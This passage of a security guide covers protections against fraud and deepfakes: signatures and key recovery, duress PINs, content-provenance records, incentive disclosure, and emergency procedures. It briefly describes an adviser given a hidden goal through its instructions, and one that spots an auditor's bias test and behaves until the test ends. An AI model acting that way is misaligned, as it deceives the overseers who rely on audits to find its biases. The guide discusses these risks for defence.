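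A valid signature proves only that somebody used the key on that exact text. A criminal who steals an unlocked device can sign, and malicious software could show an executive one order while the device signs another. An executive who believes a false report will sign an order based on it. An order signed under coercion looks identical to one signed freely. Signatures could make coercion more attractive, since a criminal who can no longer fake the executive's approval has more reason to force it.

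Signers can also lose their keys. If an order needs signatures from two particular people, and each is unable to sign 5% of the time, nobody can issue it about 10% of the time. Allowing any two of three people to sign reduces this to about 0.7%, assuming the failures are independent, but it also gives a criminal three possible pairs to target instead of one.

Replacing a lost key can make a system vulnerable to deepfakes again. If the help desk issues new keys to anyone who sounds like the chief executive, an attacker who fakes that voice can get a valid key by phone. Ulster Bank advises against verifying callers by facts that others can look up, such as their job role, line manager or start date. A company could go further and require executives to replace a key in person.

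### Duress signals

A duress signal lets a threatened person call for help while appearing to obey. For example, a clerk might have a second PIN that opens the payment system as usual but silently alerts a security team and holds any transfer. The screen must look exactly as it does after a normal login, or the signal could put the clerk in danger.

The signal can also defeat a fake kidnapping. A parent on the phone with the supposed kidnapper may be too frightened to hang up and check with the school, but a colleague who receives the alert can call the school for them.

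Criminals can defeat a duress signal if they know about it, or if they hold the hostage until the money arrives. The signal is therefore weak protection for cryptocurrency transfers, which normally arrive within minutes. People may forget a PIN they have never used, so they need to practise, and some will enter it by accident. If a security team responded to frequent false alarms by phoning the clerk to ask whether everything is all right, the call would give the signal away.

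Blackmail may last for weeks, so a silent alarm is less use against it than an employer's promise to support victims.

### Records of where media came from

Provenance records are meant to prove that a picture or recording is genuine, so that people don't have to recognise every fake. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology companies and broadcasters. *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, explains how the standard works. A camera or editing program attaches signed information about the file's origin and edits. A more durable version adds an invisible watermark and a digital fingerprint, so that software can find the record again if the attached information is lost.

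The record shows a file's history, but it can't show whether the recorded scene is what it appears to be. For example, a camera will sign a genuine recording of an actor or a staged explosion. Deshmukh and colleagues add that the standard depends on voluntary adoption and doesn't address the huge amount of unmarked media already in circulation.

When few genuine videos carry a record, a missing record is almost no evidence that a video is fake. Suppose fakes never carry a valid record. If only 5% of genuine videos carry one, a missing record is just 1.05 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine video (1 / 0.95), and should hardly change anyone's mind. If 99% of genuine videos carry one, a missing record is 100 times as likely for a fake (1 / 0.01), and anyone who receives a video without one should be very suspicious.

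That suggests using these records first where one organisation controls the whole process and need not wait for others to adopt the standard. A hospital could require its scanners to sign every image and its software to reject any image without a valid signature. If someone then altered a scan on the hospital's network, as Mirsky and colleagues did, the signature would no longer be valid and the software would reject the image before a radiologist saw it.

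The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* recommends that organisations use provenance to keep a verifiable record of what they publish. A government that digitally signed all its videos could quickly disown a forged video announcing its surrender. It would also find it harder to dismiss an embarrassing video as fake if it had signed it. Provenance doesn't help a clerk who receives an ordinary phone call, because the call carries no such record.

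### Disclosure and advice that people can contest

Call-backs and signatures do little against manipulation, because the manipulator may be who they claim to be and say nothing false. A clerk using a payment program needs to know what the vendor gains from each recommendation and which options the program left out. If the vendor earns a fee on automatic payments, a notice saying so should appear beside the recommendation, where the clerk will see it while deciding.

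Disclosure has limits. An attacker who adds a hidden goal to an adviser's instructions will not disclose it, and the vendor may not know about it. Disclosure may also fail to weaken an influence, as with Uber's messages to drivers about their earnings.

A clerk who controls a decision needs a practical way to contest the adviser's recommendation. The adviser could show the best alternative and the strongest case for it, with links to evidence that the clerk can check elsewhere. The clerk must also be free to reject the advice without missing a target or having to write a long justification. If the adviser is corrupted, its opposing argument would be of little use, so large decisions need an opposing argument from a person or system that relies on different information.

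An auditor can look for hidden goals with a version of the tracking test. They could take 100 past purchasing decisions, swap the suppliers' names while leaving prices and quality unchanged, and ask the adviser again. If it keeps favouring one supplier's name over the better offer, it is biased towards that supplier. The test finds only the biases that the auditor thinks to look for, and an adviser that detected the test could give unbiased recommendations until it was over.

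### Emergencies and locked-out users

Every safeguard will sometimes block a person who should be in control. A finance director may lose a phone on the day a supplier needs paying, or a plant manager may discover a leak while the only other authorised person is on a plane. If the rules have no exceptions, people will get around them by sharing passwords or leaving a signing device in an unlocked drawer.

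A planned emergency procedure is safer, but criminals will claim that every fraudulent request is an emergency. One solution is to let one person take actions the company can easily undo, but require a second person for those it can't. Any finance employee could then freeze a payment, but nobody could release one alone. A forged call might still cause a needless freeze, which would usually cost much less than a fraudulent transfer.

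This division works less well where stopping is dangerous. Cutting off a hospital's electricity or shutting down a chemical process too quickly could kill people, so even a stop order may need a check by a second person. Someone must then be on duty at all hours to make that check, and operators must be able to reach them within seconds.
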